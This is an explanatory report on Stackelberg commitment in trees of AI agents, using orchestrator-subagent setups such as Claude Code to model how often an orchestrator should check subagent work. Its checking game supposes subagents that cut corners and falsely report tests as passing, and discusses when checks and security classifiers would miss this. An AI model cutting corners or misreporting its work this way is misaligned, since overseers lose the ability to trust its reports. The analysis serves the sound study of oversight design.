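# Stackelberg commitment in hierarchies of AI agents, and what happens when the leader's commitments do not bind

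## Orchestrators, subagents and leader-follower games

In game theory, a Stackelberg game (named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg) has a leader, which fixes its policy first, and followers, which choose after learning that policy. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) gives the standard example of two firms selling into one market. A firm that can commit to a quantity before its rival decides can do much better than if both decided at once.

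In many AI systems, one agent, the orchestrator, divides a task among other agents, the subagents, and uses what they send back. A subagent may delegate parts of its own task, so the agents form a tree. The orchestrator resembles a leader because it writes its instructions before any subagent starts work. Whether it is one in the game-theoretic sense also depends on whether the subagents have goals of their own and whether anything holds the orchestrator to what it announced.

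### How one such system works

Claude Code is a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic. A person types a request, and Claude, the language model behind the tool, reads files, runs commands and edits code. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* (November 2026 version), Claude can also delegate part of the work to a subagent. It decides whether to do so based on the request and short descriptions of the available subagent types, and it writes the task message itself. The subagent usually runs on the same model as Claude but starts with a fresh context window (the text a model can take into account at one time). This contains the task message, the subagent's own standing instructions and, for most types, the project's instruction files and a snapshot of the state of the code. The subagent does not see the earlier conversation with the person or the files Claude has already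 read, unless Claude launches it as a "fork", which copies the whole conversation.

When a subagent finishes, it returns a summary, and the long record of what it did stays out of Claude's context. Saving that space is much of the reason for using subagents, but it also means that Claude ordinarily judges the work by the subagent's own report.

Subagents can launch their own subagents, by default down to three layers below the main conversation. In Anthropic's example, a reviewer launches one verifier for each problem it finds. Subagents that work in parallel are peers that choose simultaneously, and none leads the others. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental, less strictly hierarchical variant in which a lead session works with teammates that message one another directly and pick tasks from a shared list.

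Claude Code examines every subagent's final report before Claude reads it. The software looks for text that imitates its own system messages or mentions permission settings, defuses the imitations and puts a warning line on top. In "auto mode", where Claude proceeds without asking the person to approve routine steps, a separate classifier model also reviews the subagent's actions and its report. Anthropic says the classifier is meant to block actions that go beyond the request, touch unrecognised infrastructure or seem to stem from hostile text that Claude has read. Both are security checks, so a subagent that ran half the tests and reported that all of them passed might well get through. Claude decides turn by turn whether anyone reruns the tests, unless a person has built a check into the system. Some steps only look like checks. For example, when a teammate in planning mode sends its plan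 to the lead for approval, the software approves it on arrival, without the lead reviewing it.

### What could serve as the leader's policy

Instructions are the most obvious way for an orchestrator to commit itself, and the weakest. Claude can message a running subagent to change its task, and the subagent treats the message as normal direction. The file that defines a type of subagent lasts longer, but a person can edit it, or ask Claude to, and new delegations use the edited version within seconds. If the task message promises that Claude will re-run every test the subagent reports as passing, nothing in the message makes Claude keep that promise.

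Permissions are much firmer. They determine which tools a subagent may use and which actions need a person's approval, and Anthropic specifies that no message from any agent can change a subagent's permission settings or replace that approval. Even the person has to use separate controls to change the session's permission mode, because asking Claude in chat doesn't change it. So Claude can choose which type of subagent to launch, and with it a set of tools, but cannot widen the permissions by sending messages partway through. It is a stretch, though, to call this the orchestrator's own commitment, since the people above it set the permissions. Permissions also limit only what the subagent can do, and don't fix how the orchestrator will respond.

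Checking rules can be soft or hard, depending on what enforces them. If Claude merely intends to check, it can drop the intention at any time. A person can instead install a hook, a small program that the software runs at a set moment. In agent teams, a hook can prevent a task from being marked complete. Claude can also write the whole plan as a script. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* explains the difference by who holds the plan. Claude decides what runs next when it uses ordinary subagents, while the script determines this in a workflow. Tuggle and Chan (2026), in *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, a tutorial on fact-checking an investor update, include making sure that the verification actually runs among the job's requirements.

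An economist would look to rewards to influence subagents, but at run time Claude does not pay its subagents and cannot fine them. Rewards are used earlier, during reinforcement learning, which shifts a model towards behaviour that scored well and is over by the time an orchestrator hands out tasks. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, surveyed this kind of training for teams of language models. Of the 84 works surveyed, ten use a reward that the whole team shares, four reward agents individually and fifteen use some hybrid. The clearest public case Zhang found of a trained orchestrator was Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot. As of May 2026, the public material on Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex did not disclose whether coordination among agents was a training target, so outsiders cannot infer a Claude Code subagent's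 "payoff" from its training.

### Payoffs, equilibrium and commitment

A payoff is a number that ranks outcomes for an agent, with higher numbers for outcomes it does more to bring about. When chance affects the outcome, the agent compares choices by their average payoff, weighted by probability. A best response is the choice that gives an agent its highest payoff, given what it expects the others to do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which each agent's choice is a best response to the others', so no agent gains by changing only its own choice. An agent can also use a mixed strategy, a policy that picks among actions with fixed probabilities, such as checking one task in four at random.

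Conitzer uses a small game to show what commitment does. The leader chooses Up or Down and the follower chooses Left or Right. Each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

| | Left | Right |
| :- | :- | :- |
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both choose at the same time, Up is better for the leader whatever the follower does. The follower can work this out, so it plays Left, and each gets 1. This is the only Nash equilibrium. If the leader instead binds itself to Down before the follower moves, the follower does better with Right. The leader then gets 2, even though Down is worse for it than Up against both Left and Right.

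A Stackelberg equilibrium is the outcome when the leader commits to the policy that is best for it, given how followers respond to each policy. The policy may be a mixed strategy, and followers then learn the probabilities but not which action will be drawn. The leader's advantage is its payoff under a binding commitment minus its payoff when all players choose simultaneously. In Conitzer's game, this advantage is 2 − 1 = 1 if the leader can commit only to Up or to Down.

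A binding commitment is a policy that the leader cannot change after announcing it. The model also requires the follower to see the commitment before choosing. Conitzer points out that just saying "Down" achieves nothing in this game. Whatever the follower has chosen, the leader gains one unit by switching back to Up, so the follower expects the switch and plays Left anyway. Such an announcement is a non-binding commitment, because the leader can still abandon it.

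A commitment is credible when followers have good reason to expect the leader to keep it. It can be credible because it is binding or for other reasons, such as that breaking it would leave the leader worse off later. An announcement is self-enforcing when the leader wants to keep it if followers believe it. "I will play Up" is self-enforcing here, but it achieves nothing because it leads back to the payoffs of 1 and 1.

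### The checking game

The most important situation for an orchestrator fits in a table of the same size. A subagent either works properly or cuts corners, and the orchestrator either checks the result or accepts the report. The orchestrator's payoff again comes first, and the numbers are illustrative.

| | Subagent works properly | Subagent cuts corners |
| :- | :- | :- |
| **Orchestrator does not check** | 10, 3 | 0, 5 |
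| **Orchestrator checks** | 8, 3 | 4, −3 |

Good work gives the orchestrator a payoff of 10, and checking reduces its payoff by 2. Bad work gives it 0 if it doesn't notice, but if it catches the bad work it can salvage some value, for a payoff of 4 after subtracting the check. The subagent gets 3 for good work whether or not the orchestrator checks. If it cuts corners, it gets 5 if it isn't caught and −3 if it is.

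No pair of definite actions is stable. If the subagent works properly, the orchestrator prefers not to check (10 against 8). If the orchestrator does not check, the subagent prefers to cut corners (5 against 3). If the subagent cuts corners, the orchestrator prefers to check (4 against 0), and if the orchestrator checks, the subagent prefers to work properly (3 against −3). Both must therefore randomize in any equilibrium, and an agent is willing to randomize only between actions that give it the same average payoff.

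Let c be the probability that the orchestrator checks. Proper work gives the subagent 3, and cutting corners gives it 5(1 − c) − 3c, or 5 − 8c. The two are equal when c = 1/4. Let k be the probability that the subagent cuts corners. Not checking gives the orchestrator 10(1 − k), and checking gives it 8(1 − k) + 4k, or 8 − 4k. These are equal when k = 1/3. So in the only Nash equilibrium the orchestrator checks a quarter of the time, the subagent cuts corners a third of the time, and their payoffs are 6.67 and 3. The subagent cuts corners undetected on one task in four (1/3 × 3/4).

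In this equilibrium, each side's probability depends only on the other side's payoffs. If the subagent's payoff from getting caught is −11 instead of −3, the checking rate falls to 1/8. The subagent still cuts corners a third of the time and the orchestrator still averages 6.67, because the less frequent checks exactly offset the harsher penalty. The orchestrator does benefit if each check reduces its payoff by 1 instead of 2. The rate of corner-cutting then drops to 1/6 and the orchestrator's payoff rises to 8.33. Commitment would also help. If the orchestrator could bind itself to checking slightly more than a quarter of the time, proper work would be the subagent's best response.

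### When a subagent counts as a player

This analysis requires the subagent's behaviour to follow a consistent ranking of outcomes that differs somewhere from the orchestrator's, but it doesn't require the subagent to want anything. For a Claude Code subagent, it is not obvious where the difference would come from. The subagent doesn't benefit from saving effort, and nobody docks it 6 points when Claude finds a skipped test. The payoffs most plausibly summarise habits left over from training. If training rewarded reports that looked complete, a model might produce them more readily when it expects nobody to check. The subagent must also have some idea of the checking policy, because its behaviour has to shift with that policy. A subagent with a fresh context has only the information in its prompt and files, plus a record of earlier jobs if someone has given it a persistent memory.

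The conflict can also be milder than shirking. *Bilevel Coordinated Reflection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) models the orchestrator as leader and the workers as followers, and gives each worker a payoff that covers only its own subtask. The value of the whole output is the sum of these local payoffs plus a term for each pair of subtasks that interact, for example through a shared interface. If no such term is larger than κ in size, and no worker interacts with more than d others, then when a worker changes its output, the resulting changes in its own payoff and the system's differ by at most 2dκ. If κ = 0, the two changes are equal. Workers in this model never slack, but a worker can still damage the whole by doing its own part well, and the remedy is a better division of the task more than a threat of inspection.

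If all agents share one goal, binding the leader adds nothing. When the subagent in the checking game has the orchestrator's payoffs, it does best by working properly, whether the orchestrator checks (8 against 4) or not (10 against 0). The orchestrator then has no reason to check, and both get 10. More generally, when every agent has the same payoffs, the best outcome for the group is already a Nash equilibrium, because no agent can improve on it by changing its own action alone. The leader may still need to announce its part, since two agents with the same goal can settle on incompatible file formats, but the announcement is self-enforcing. Commitment also can't influence a subagent that fails at a fixed rate because the task is too hard for it. In that case, with these payoffs, the orchestrator should check whenever the failure rate is above one third.

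Commitment matters when subagents respond to what the orchestrator will do but do not quite share its aims. How often real systems meet both conditions is an empirical question. One theoretical question is whether a commitment by the top orchestrator can steer the whole tree. An orchestrator may fix a checking rule for the subagents it launches, but those subagents set the terms for the layer below, and agents in separate branches choose simultaneously. This arrangement is called a mixed hierarchy in this report. Another question is how much of the leader's advantage remains if the commitment does not bind. The orchestrator wants the subagent to expect a check while it works, but once the work is properly done, checking lowers the orchestrator's payoff by 2 and gains nothing.

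## What a binding commitment is worth against one follower

Suppose that the orchestrator in the checking game can bind itself to checking with probability c. The subagent learns c before it starts, but not whether the orchestrator will check its own piece of work. Working properly gives the subagent 3, as before, and cutting corners gives it 5 − 8c, so it cuts corners when c is below 1/4 and works properly when c is above 1/4. The orchestrator gets 4c if the subagent cuts corners and 10 − 2c if it works properly. As c rises from zero, the orchestrator's payoff rises towards 1, jumps to 9.5 at c = 1/4 and then falls, because further checking reduces the payoff without changing what the subagent does. The best rate to commit to is therefore 1/4, provided that the subagent works properly at that rate, where it is indifferent between the two.

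Simultaneous choice gave the orchestrator 6.67, so the leader's advantage is 2.83. The orchestrator checks a quarter of the time with or without commitment. Only the subagent changes its behaviour, cutting corners a third of the time in the Nash equilibrium and never under the binding rate. Without commitment, the equilibrium requires enough bad work to make checking worthwhile, and a binding rate removes that requirement. The subagent gets 3 either way, so the whole gain goes to the orchestrator.

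Commitment also lets the orchestrator benefit from harsher penalties. Lowering the subagent's payoff from getting caught to −11 did not raise the orchestrator's payoff in the Nash equilibrium. An orchestrator that can bind itself needs to check only one task in eight under the harsher penalty, and its payoff rises from 9.5 to 9.75. If, under the original penalty, each check lowers the orchestrator's payoff by x instead of 2, for any x below 6, the orchestrator gets 10 − 5x/3 in the Nash equilibrium and 10 − x/4 with the binding rate. The advantage of commitment is therefore 17x/12, which grows with x and is zero when x is zero.

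### Committing to an action or to a probability

An orchestrator that can commit only to a definite action can get part of the 2.83 gain. Its best commitment is to always check, which makes the subagent work properly and gives the orchestrator 8, or 1.33 more than the Nash equilibrium. Committing to a probability of checking adds the other 1.5. *On the value of commitment* (Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer, 2014) treats the value of pure commitment, the value of mixed commitment and the ratio between the two as separate quantities. In the checking game the ratio is 9.5 to 8, or about 1.19. A hook that reruns the tests after every task is a pure commitment, so it gives the orchestrator at most 8.

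Mixing also helps in the game with Up and Down, where committing to Down raised the leader's payoff from 1 to 2. Conitzer shows that the leader can average 2.49 by committing to play Up with probability 0.49 and Down with probability 0.51, because Right is still the follower's best response. As the two probabilities approach one half, the leader's payoff approaches 2.5. The follower's payoff falls towards 0.5, compared with 1 in the Nash equilibrium. Commitment can therefore harm the follower, and the subagent avoided harm in the checking game only because of the particular payoffs in that game.

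Committing to a single action can be worse than not committing. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, a player who openly commits to Rock loses to Paper every time, while one who commits to playing each action with probability one third does as well on average as without committing. In every two-player zero-sum game, where each player gains exactly what the other loses, the best mixed commitment likewise neither helps nor hurts the leader. This is essentially John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928.

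A mixed commitment works only if the draw stays hidden from the subagent. Suppose the orchestrator randomly chooses one task in four to check, and the subagent can see in advance which ones were chosen. The subagent works properly on those and cuts corners on the rest, so the orchestrator averages 2 (a quarter of 8 plus three quarters of 0). This is much worse than always checking, and also worse than the Nash equilibrium.

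| What the orchestrator does | What the subagent does | Orchestrator's payoff | Subagent's payoff |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Makes no commitment (Nash equilibrium) | Cuts corners a third of the time | 6.67 | 3 |
| Commits to never checking | Cuts corners | 0 | 5 |
| Commits to always checking | Works properly | 8 | 3 |
| Commits to a rate of 1/4, with the draw visible | Works properly only on the tasks drawn | 2 | 4.5 |
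| Commits to a rate of 1/4, with the draw hidden | Works properly, if it resolves the tie that way | 9.5 | 3 |
| Commits to a rate of 0.30, with the draw hidden | Works properly | 9.4 | 3 |

### A guarantee for the leader

*Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proves that being able to commit to a mixed strategy never hurts a leader facing one follower. The leader's payoffs are at least as high as in any Nash or correlated equilibrium of the simultaneous game. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of actions from a known distribution and privately tells each player its own action, and no player gains by disobeying.

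Suppose the leader commits to the strategy it plays in any given Nash equilibrium. Every action the follower used in that equilibrium is still a best response, because the follower faces the same probabilities as before. If the follower picks whichever of these actions is best for the leader, the leader gets the highest of the payoffs instead of their average, so it does at least as well as in the equilibrium. In the checking game, the Nash equilibrium gives the leader 9.5 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3, which averages to 6.67.

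This guarantee applies to the best commitment, and a leader can choose a bad one. For example, an orchestrator that binds itself to a rate of 0.2 gets 0.8. The leader must also be free to randomize, as Rock-Paper-Scissors shows, and the follower must learn the policy and respond to it. There must also be only one follower, since Von Stengel and Zamir found that most of their conclusions no longer hold with three or more players.

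### Computing the best commitment

An orchestrator can't try every probability, because there are infinitely many. Even a grid of them soon becomes too large to search. With ten ways of checking and probabilities in whole percentages, there are more than four trillion policies. Conitzer describes a much faster method, which he published with Tuomas Sandholm in 2006. It uses linear programs, which maximise a weighted sum of some variables while keeping other weighted sums of them within set limits.

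The method takes the follower's actions one at a time. For each action j, it finds the policy that is best for the leader among those to which j is a best response. Write p(i) for the probability of the leader's action i, and L(i, j) and F(i, j) for the leader's and the follower's payoffs. The program for action j is then:

- maximise the sum over i of p(i) · L(i, j);
- keep the sum over i of p(i) · [F(i, j) − F(i, k)] at zero or more, for every other follower action k;
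- keep every p(i) at zero or more, with a total of 1.

If no policy makes j a best response, that program has no solution. The leader takes the highest of the remaining answers.

The checking game needs two linear programs, one for each action the follower can take. For proper work, the orchestrator maximises 10 − 2c subject to 3 ≥ 5 − 8c, which means c ≥ 1/4. The maximum is at c = 1/4, with a payoff of 9.5. For cutting corners, it maximises 4c subject to 5 − 8c ≥ 3, which means c ≤ 1/4. The maximum is again at c = 1/4, but the payoff is only 1, so the orchestrator chooses the solution with proper work.

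Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time, so the method works on large tables. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game is PPAD-complete, which computer scientists usually take as a reason to stop looking for a fast algorithm. Somewhat surprisingly, then, the problem with a leader is easier. For a real orchestrator, filling in the table would be harder than solving the linear programs, because the method needs the subagent's payoffs as well as the orchestrator's, and nobody has a list of a language model's payoffs.

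*Commitment to Correlated Strategies* (Conitzer and Korzhyk, 2011) merges the programs into one, which gives an easy proof of the other half of von Stengel and Zamir's theorem. In the merged program, the leader chooses a joint distribution over both players' actions, tells the follower its part and carries out its own. The only constraint is that the follower must want to obey. A correlated equilibrium also requires that the leader want to obey. Adding a constraint can never raise a maximum, so the committed leader does at least as well as in any correlated equilibrium. The leader doesn't need a mediator's messages either. Its payoff is an average over the messages it might send, so it can always send the one with the highest payoff, which is equivalent to committing to an ordinary mixed strategy.

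In the checking game, the second constraint lowers the orchestrator's payoff by 2.83, because the orchestrator is free to skip a pointless check. Let a and b be the probabilities of proper and bad work without a check, and d and e the probabilities of proper and bad work with one. The subagent obeys if a ≤ 3d and b ≥ 3e. The orchestrator obeys if a ≥ 2b and d ≤ 2e. Together these give a ≥ 2b ≥ 6e ≥ 3d ≥ a, so all of them must be equalities. The only solution is the Nash equilibrium, where the orchestrator's payoff is 6.67, so a mediator cannot improve on it. Without the orchestrator's two conditions, the best solution is a = 3/4 and d = 1/4, with no bad work and a payoff of 9.5.

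### When the follower is indifferent

Both linear programs give a rate of 1/4, but the orchestrator's payoff is 9.5 in one and 1 in the other. At that rate the subagent gets 3 whatever it does, so its payoffs don't determine which of the two the orchestrator receives. If the subagent cuts corners with probability q, the orchestrator gets 9.5 − 8.5q, and when q exceeds one third, the orchestrator would have done better in the Nash equilibrium.

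Most of the literature assumes that an indifferent follower does what the leader prefers, and calls the result a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. The assumption is optimistic, but without it the leader can be left with no best commitment. If the subagent always cuts corners when it is indifferent, the orchestrator can commit to 0.26 and get 9.48, or to 0.251 and get 9.498, and so on, getting as close to 9.5 as it likes without reaching it. The optimistic assumption lets it reach 9.5. In *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (2004), an earlier version of their work, von Stengel and Zamir showed that the leader's equilibrium payoff is unique in generic games (roughly, all games except those whose payoffs coincide in special ways). So 9.5 is a fair estimate of what commitment is worth here.

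1/4 is not necessarily a sensible rate to announce. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, call an optimal commitment unstable if the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. They fixed the follower's payoffs, drew the leader's at random from any continuous distribution, and proved that with probability one there is a single optimal commitment, which is either pure or both mixed and unstable. If the follower's payoffs are random too, a pure optimum is stable with probability one, while a mixed optimum is still unstable. A leader that needs to randomise should therefore expect the follower to be indifferent between the response the leader wants and one that leaves the leader worse off.

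The proof groups the leader's policies into regions by the follower's best response. Within each region the leader's payoff is linear, so it is highest at a corner. In the checking game the regions run from 0 to 1/4 and from 1/4 to 1, so the leader only needs to compare 0, 1/4 and 1. If a mixed policy is the unique optimum, it lies where two regions meet, so the follower is indifferent between two actions. The leader would also be indifferent between them only if two unrelated sums of its payoffs happened to be equal, which has probability zero.

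The drop is seldom tiny, either. When the leader's payoffs are drawn uniformly from the range −W to W, Bulinski and colleagues show that the chance of a mixed optimum with a drop of at most Δ is no more than Δ/W times a constant that depends on the number of actions. They add that this doesn't make a large drop likely, since the optimum may well be pure. Payoffs in a real system are not random draws, and whole families of games are exceptions. In zero-sum games, for example, every optimal commitment is stable. But the tie in the checking game would persist if the payoffs changed slightly. A small change to the subagent's payoffs would move the critical rate, and a small change to the orchestrator's would leave it at 1/4.

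The jump at 1/4 is what makes commitment valuable. *The (No) Value of Commitment* (Hancart, 2025) proved that when the follower has finitely many actions, and under mild conditions on the payoffs, the leader gains nothing from commitment if its payoff varies continuously with its policy at the optimum. The checking game shows roughly why. At a rate of 1/4, with the subagent working properly, the orchestrator would gain 2 for every check it dropped, but it doesn't check less because the subagent would abruptly switch to cutting corners. If a slightly lower rate led to only slightly worse results, the orchestrator wouldn't have this reason to stay at 1/4. Therefore, whenever a leader profits from commitment in a game of this kind, a small change in its policy can cause a sudden drop in its payoff.

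Raising the rate from 1/4 to 0.30 lowers the orchestrator's payoff by 0.1, to 9.4, and avoids the drop of 8.5. Cutting corners then gives the subagent 2.6, against 3 for proper work, so it is no longer indifferent. In general, setting the rate m above 1/4 lowers the orchestrator's payoff by 2m and makes proper work better for the subagent by 8m. The margin also covers some error in the orchestrator's estimates. If undetected corner-cutting were worth 5.5 to the subagent instead of 5, a rate of 1/4 would fail outright, but 0.30 would still be enough. If it were worth 6, the orchestrator would need a rate of one third.

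Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, worked out how far this holds in general. Their follower may choose any action that falls short of its best payoff by less than δ, and they assume it picks the one that is worst for the leader. The result is the same whether the leader misjudged the follower's payoffs or the follower misread the policy or reasoned badly. The remedy is to blend the optimal policy with one under which the follower strongly prefers the action the leader wants. In the checking game, always checking makes proper work better for the follower by 6. To get a margin of 0.4, the orchestrator gives always checking a weight of 0.4/6, or one part in fifteen, and the blended checking rate is exactly 0.30.

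How much the leader loses by being robust depends on what Gan and colleagues call the inducibility gap, Δ. It is the largest number such that, for every follower action, some policy makes that action better for the follower than all the others by at least Δ. They prove that, with all payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a robust leader loses at most δ/Δ compared with the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, as long as δ is smaller than Δ. The bound can be very loose. For a margin of 0.4 in the checking game, it allows a loss of 2 on the original scale, when the true loss is 0.1. The bound is loose here because Δ has to cover every follower action, including cutting corners, which the orchestrator does not want to encourage. Finding the best robust policy is NP-hard in general, so there is probably no fast method for large games, but the simple blend can be used without finding it.

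A margin does not help when the leader's policy does not affect the tie. Suppose that a subagent can document its code or leave it undocumented, and that this choice affects the orchestrator's payoff but not the subagent's, however often the orchestrator checks. The inducibility gap is then zero. No checking rate gives the subagent a reason to write the documentation, so the orchestrator's payoff depends on the subagent's habits, which the commitment cannot change. Game theorists can set such cases aside as non-generic, but that is harder with language models, because training may well have left them indifferent between many options that affect an orchestrator's payoff.

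## How commitments work in a tree of agents

*Efficiently Solving Mixed-Hierarchy Games with Quasi-Policy Approximations* (Khan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines an equilibrium for mixed hierarchies, in which a follower can also be a leader, and presents a program that approximates it. The agents in the paper are robots planning where to drive, but the definition applies to any agents with payoffs.

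### The equilibrium condition

Khan and colleagues draw an arrow from each leader to each of its direct followers, and they allow every agent at most one direct leader. The arrows then form one or more separate trees. From the position of any agent i, the other agents fall into three groups:

- L(i), the leaders above it, from its direct leader up to the top of its tree;
- F(i), the followers below it, on every layer;
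- N(i), everyone else.

Agent i responds to L(i), leads F(i) and chooses simultaneously with its peers N(i), which can be on other layers. For example, if agent 1 leads agents 2 and 3, and agent 2 leads agent 4, then agent 3 is a peer of both 2 and 4. The model is an ordinary simultaneous game if there are no arrows, and a chain of Stackelberg leaders if all the agents are in a single line.

Write xᵢ for agent i's policy and uᵢ for its payoff. (Khan and colleagues have their robots minimise costs, which comes to the same thing with the sign reversed.) A response rule φⱼ gives the policy that follower j chooses for each combination of its leaders' policies, and an asterisk marks equilibrium values. At a mixed-hierarchy equilibrium, every agent's own policy and those of its followers solve this problem:

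- maximise uᵢ(x\*L(i), xᵢ, xF(i), x\*N(i)) over xᵢ and xF(i);
- keep xᵢ within agent i's own constraints, gᵢ(xᵢ) = 0;
- keep xⱼ = φⱼ(xL(j)) for every agent j in F(i).

Agent i takes as given what its leaders have fixed and what its peers are doing, then picks the policy that is best for it, knowing that each agent below will adjust according to its response rule. In the first line, agent i also chooses its followers' policies, but the third line removes that choice. The condition is nested because φⱼ is the solution to agent j's own problem, which contains the response rules of the agents below j. The natural way to solve it is therefore from the bottom up, by backward induction.

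Khan and colleagues assume that each φⱼ depends on the policies of all the leaders above j, so an agent at the bottom must know the top agent's commitment as well as its direct leader's. They also assume that each combination of leaders' policies at equilibrium produces exactly one best response from the agents below.

An arrow in this model covers everything an agent decides. *Feedback Stackelberg-Nash equilibria in difference games with quasi-hierarchical interactions and inequality constraints* (Mohapatra, Reddy and Zaccour, 2025) studies pairs of players in which one leads on only some decisions. In its example, a manufacturer sets its wholesale price, a retailer responds with a shop price, and the two then choose their advertising budgets simultaneously. An orchestrator that fixes the task in advance but decides about checking while the subagent works is in much the same position, because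 it leads on the task and plays the simultaneous checking game on everything else.

### Three agents and a shared compute budget

Suppose three agents draw on the same computing capacity. The unit value is 24 − Q, where Q is the total number of units all three use, so it falls as they use more. An agent that uses q units earns q(24 − Q).

When all three agents choose simultaneously, an agent that uses q units while the other two use S in total earns q(24 − S − q). This is highest at q = (24 − S)/2. The agents are identical, so each uses 6 units. The unit value is then 24 − 18 = 6, and each agent earns 36.

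Now suppose agent 1 leads and the other two are peers below it. Once agent 1 has committed to q₁, the peers best respond to each other by each using (24 − q₁)/3, which is also the unit value. Agent 1 therefore earns q₁(24 − q₁)/3, which is highest at q₁ = 12. The peers then use 4 each, the unit value is 4, and the payoffs are 48 for agent 1 and 16 for each peer.

In a chain, agent 1 leads agent 2, which leads agent 3. Agent 3 uses half of what the others leave, (24 − q₁ − q₂)/2 units, so each unit is also worth (24 − q₁ − q₂)/2. Agent 2 anticipates this and earns q₂(24 − q₁ − q₂)/2, which is highest when q₂ = (24 − q₁)/2. Each unit is then worth (24 − q₁)/4, so agent 1 earns q₁(24 − q₁)/4 and again chooses 12. The agents use 12, 6 and 3 units and earn 36, 18 and 9.

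A fourth structure uses all three of Khan and colleagues' groups. Agent 1 leads agent 2, while agent 3 belongs to another branch and sees neither choice. For a given q₃, agent 1 takes half of what agent 3 leaves and agent 2 takes a quarter. Agent 3's best response is 4.8 units, so agent 1 uses 9.6 and agent 2 uses 4.8.

| Structure | Units used | Payoffs | Joint payoff |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| All simultaneous | 6, 6, 6 | 36, 36, 36 | 108 |
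| Agent 1 leads agent 2, agent 3 is a peer of both | 9.6, 4.8, 4.8 | 46.08, 23.04, 23.04 | 92.16 |
| Agent 1 leads two peers | 12, 4, 4 | 48, 16, 16 | 80 |
| Chain of three | 12, 6, 3 | 36, 18, 9 | 63 |

All these results depend on agent 1 being bound by its commitment. When the two peers use 8 units in total, agent 1 would rather use 8 than the 12 it committed to.

The leader's advantage is 12 when it leads two peers and zero when it leads a chain, although agent 1 uses 12 units in both cases. In the chain, agent 2 has a follower of its own, so it takes 6 units instead of 4 and pushes agent 3 down from 4 to 3. Agents 2 and 3 together then use 9 units instead of 8, which lowers the value of each of agent 1's units by a quarter. Agent 1 still benefits from its own commitment, because it would earn only 23.04 if it stood beside a chain of the other two, as agent 3 does in the second row. But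 agent 2's commitment reduces agent 1's earnings by 12, which cancels the advantage agent 1 would have had from leading two peers.

Longer chains are worse. The same derivation for other numbers of agents gives these payoffs to agent 1:

| Agents | All simultaneous | Agent 1 leads all the others, who are peers | Agent 1 heads a chain |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 2 | 64 | 72 | 72 |
| 3 | 36 | 48 | 36 |
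| 4 | 23.04 | 36 | 18 |
| 5 | 16 | 28.8 | 9 |

In a chain of four or more agents, the top agent would be better off if no agent could commit to anything. The guarantee that von Stengel and Zamir proved for a leader with one follower therefore fails in a case as simple as a chain of four. Adding one layer to one branch is enough to reduce the leader's advantage. With four agents, agent 1 earns 36 when it leads three peers, but 28.8 when one of those three leads another.

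### A leader's advantage is not good governance

The three agents earn the most together, 144, when they use 12 units in total. When they choose simultaneously they already use 18, and each kind of leadership in the table makes the overuse worse. The leader claims a large share early so that the others will take less, but they cut back by less than it adds. Compared with simultaneous choice, agent 1 gains 12 when it leads two peers, and the peers lose 40 between them. In the chain, nobody gains and the group loses 45.

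Even a leader that cares only about the joint payoff can do no better in this game than use nothing, because it can commit only to its own use. If agent 1 is such a leader over two peers, the peers use 8 units each and the joint payoff is 128. In a chain, agent 2 takes 12 units and agent 3 takes 6, for a joint payoff of 108, which is no better than simultaneous choice.

A leader could do better with a rule that reacts to what followers do. Agent 1 might bind itself to use 4 units if each peer uses 4, and otherwise to use all the remaining capacity, which makes the unit value zero. If one peer complies, the other earns 48 by complying and nothing by using a different amount. When both comply, agent 1 also earns 48, and the joint payoff reaches 144. The same threat would also support a much less attractive rule, under which agent 1 uses almost 12 units and leaves the peers almost nothing. Both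 rules require agent 1 to observe the peers' use before it acts, and to carry out a punishment that reduces its own payoff to zero. Whether a binding commitment improves a system therefore depends on what the leader wants and what it can bind itself to, and the size of the leader's advantage doesn't measure either of these.

Leadership can also help every agent if the right one leads. *Rethinking Priority Scheduling for Sequential Multi-Agent Decision Making in Stackelberg Games* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives this example, in which agent A picks the row, agent B picks the column, and each cell lists A's payoff first.

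| | Left | Right |
| :- | :- | :- |
| **Up** | 40, 40 | 0, 0 |
| **Down** | 80, 0 | 20, 20 |

If A leads, it commits to Up, B responds with Left, and each gets 40. If B leads, A responds to either column with Down, so B picks Right and each gets 20, the same outcome as when they choose simultaneously. A's commitment is valuable here because A is the agent that would otherwise be tempted to exploit B for 80.

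Liu and colleagues argue that changing the order of the agents in a chain nearly always changes the equilibrium. Each order of n agents gives n conditions on n policies. A set of policies that was an equilibrium under two orders would have to satisfy 2n conditions at once, which is normally impossible unless the game has special structure. They conclude that designers shouldn't simply accept the order an environment supplies, and they trained a program to choose the order as the situation changes. In a tree of language-model agents, the order usually follows from which agent launched which. This is convenient for dividing work, but there is no particular reason it should put the agents with the most useful commitments at the top.

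### Computing the equilibrium

The compute game is easy to solve by hand because every response is linear. Robots have to steer around each other, which makes their payoffs and constraints nonlinear, so Khan and colleagues needed a numerical method.

The method uses the fact that no small change to an agent's best plan improves its payoff. The relevant derivatives, adjusted for the constraints, are therefore zero. The resulting equations are called the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions. The program first writes these equations for the agents at the bottom of the tree. It then calculates how much each bottom agent's plan shifts when a leader's plan shifts slightly, and uses this slope in place of the unknown response rule in the equations of the agent above. It repeats this layer by layer up to the top. Finally, it solves all the agents' equations together to account for peers choosing simultaneously.

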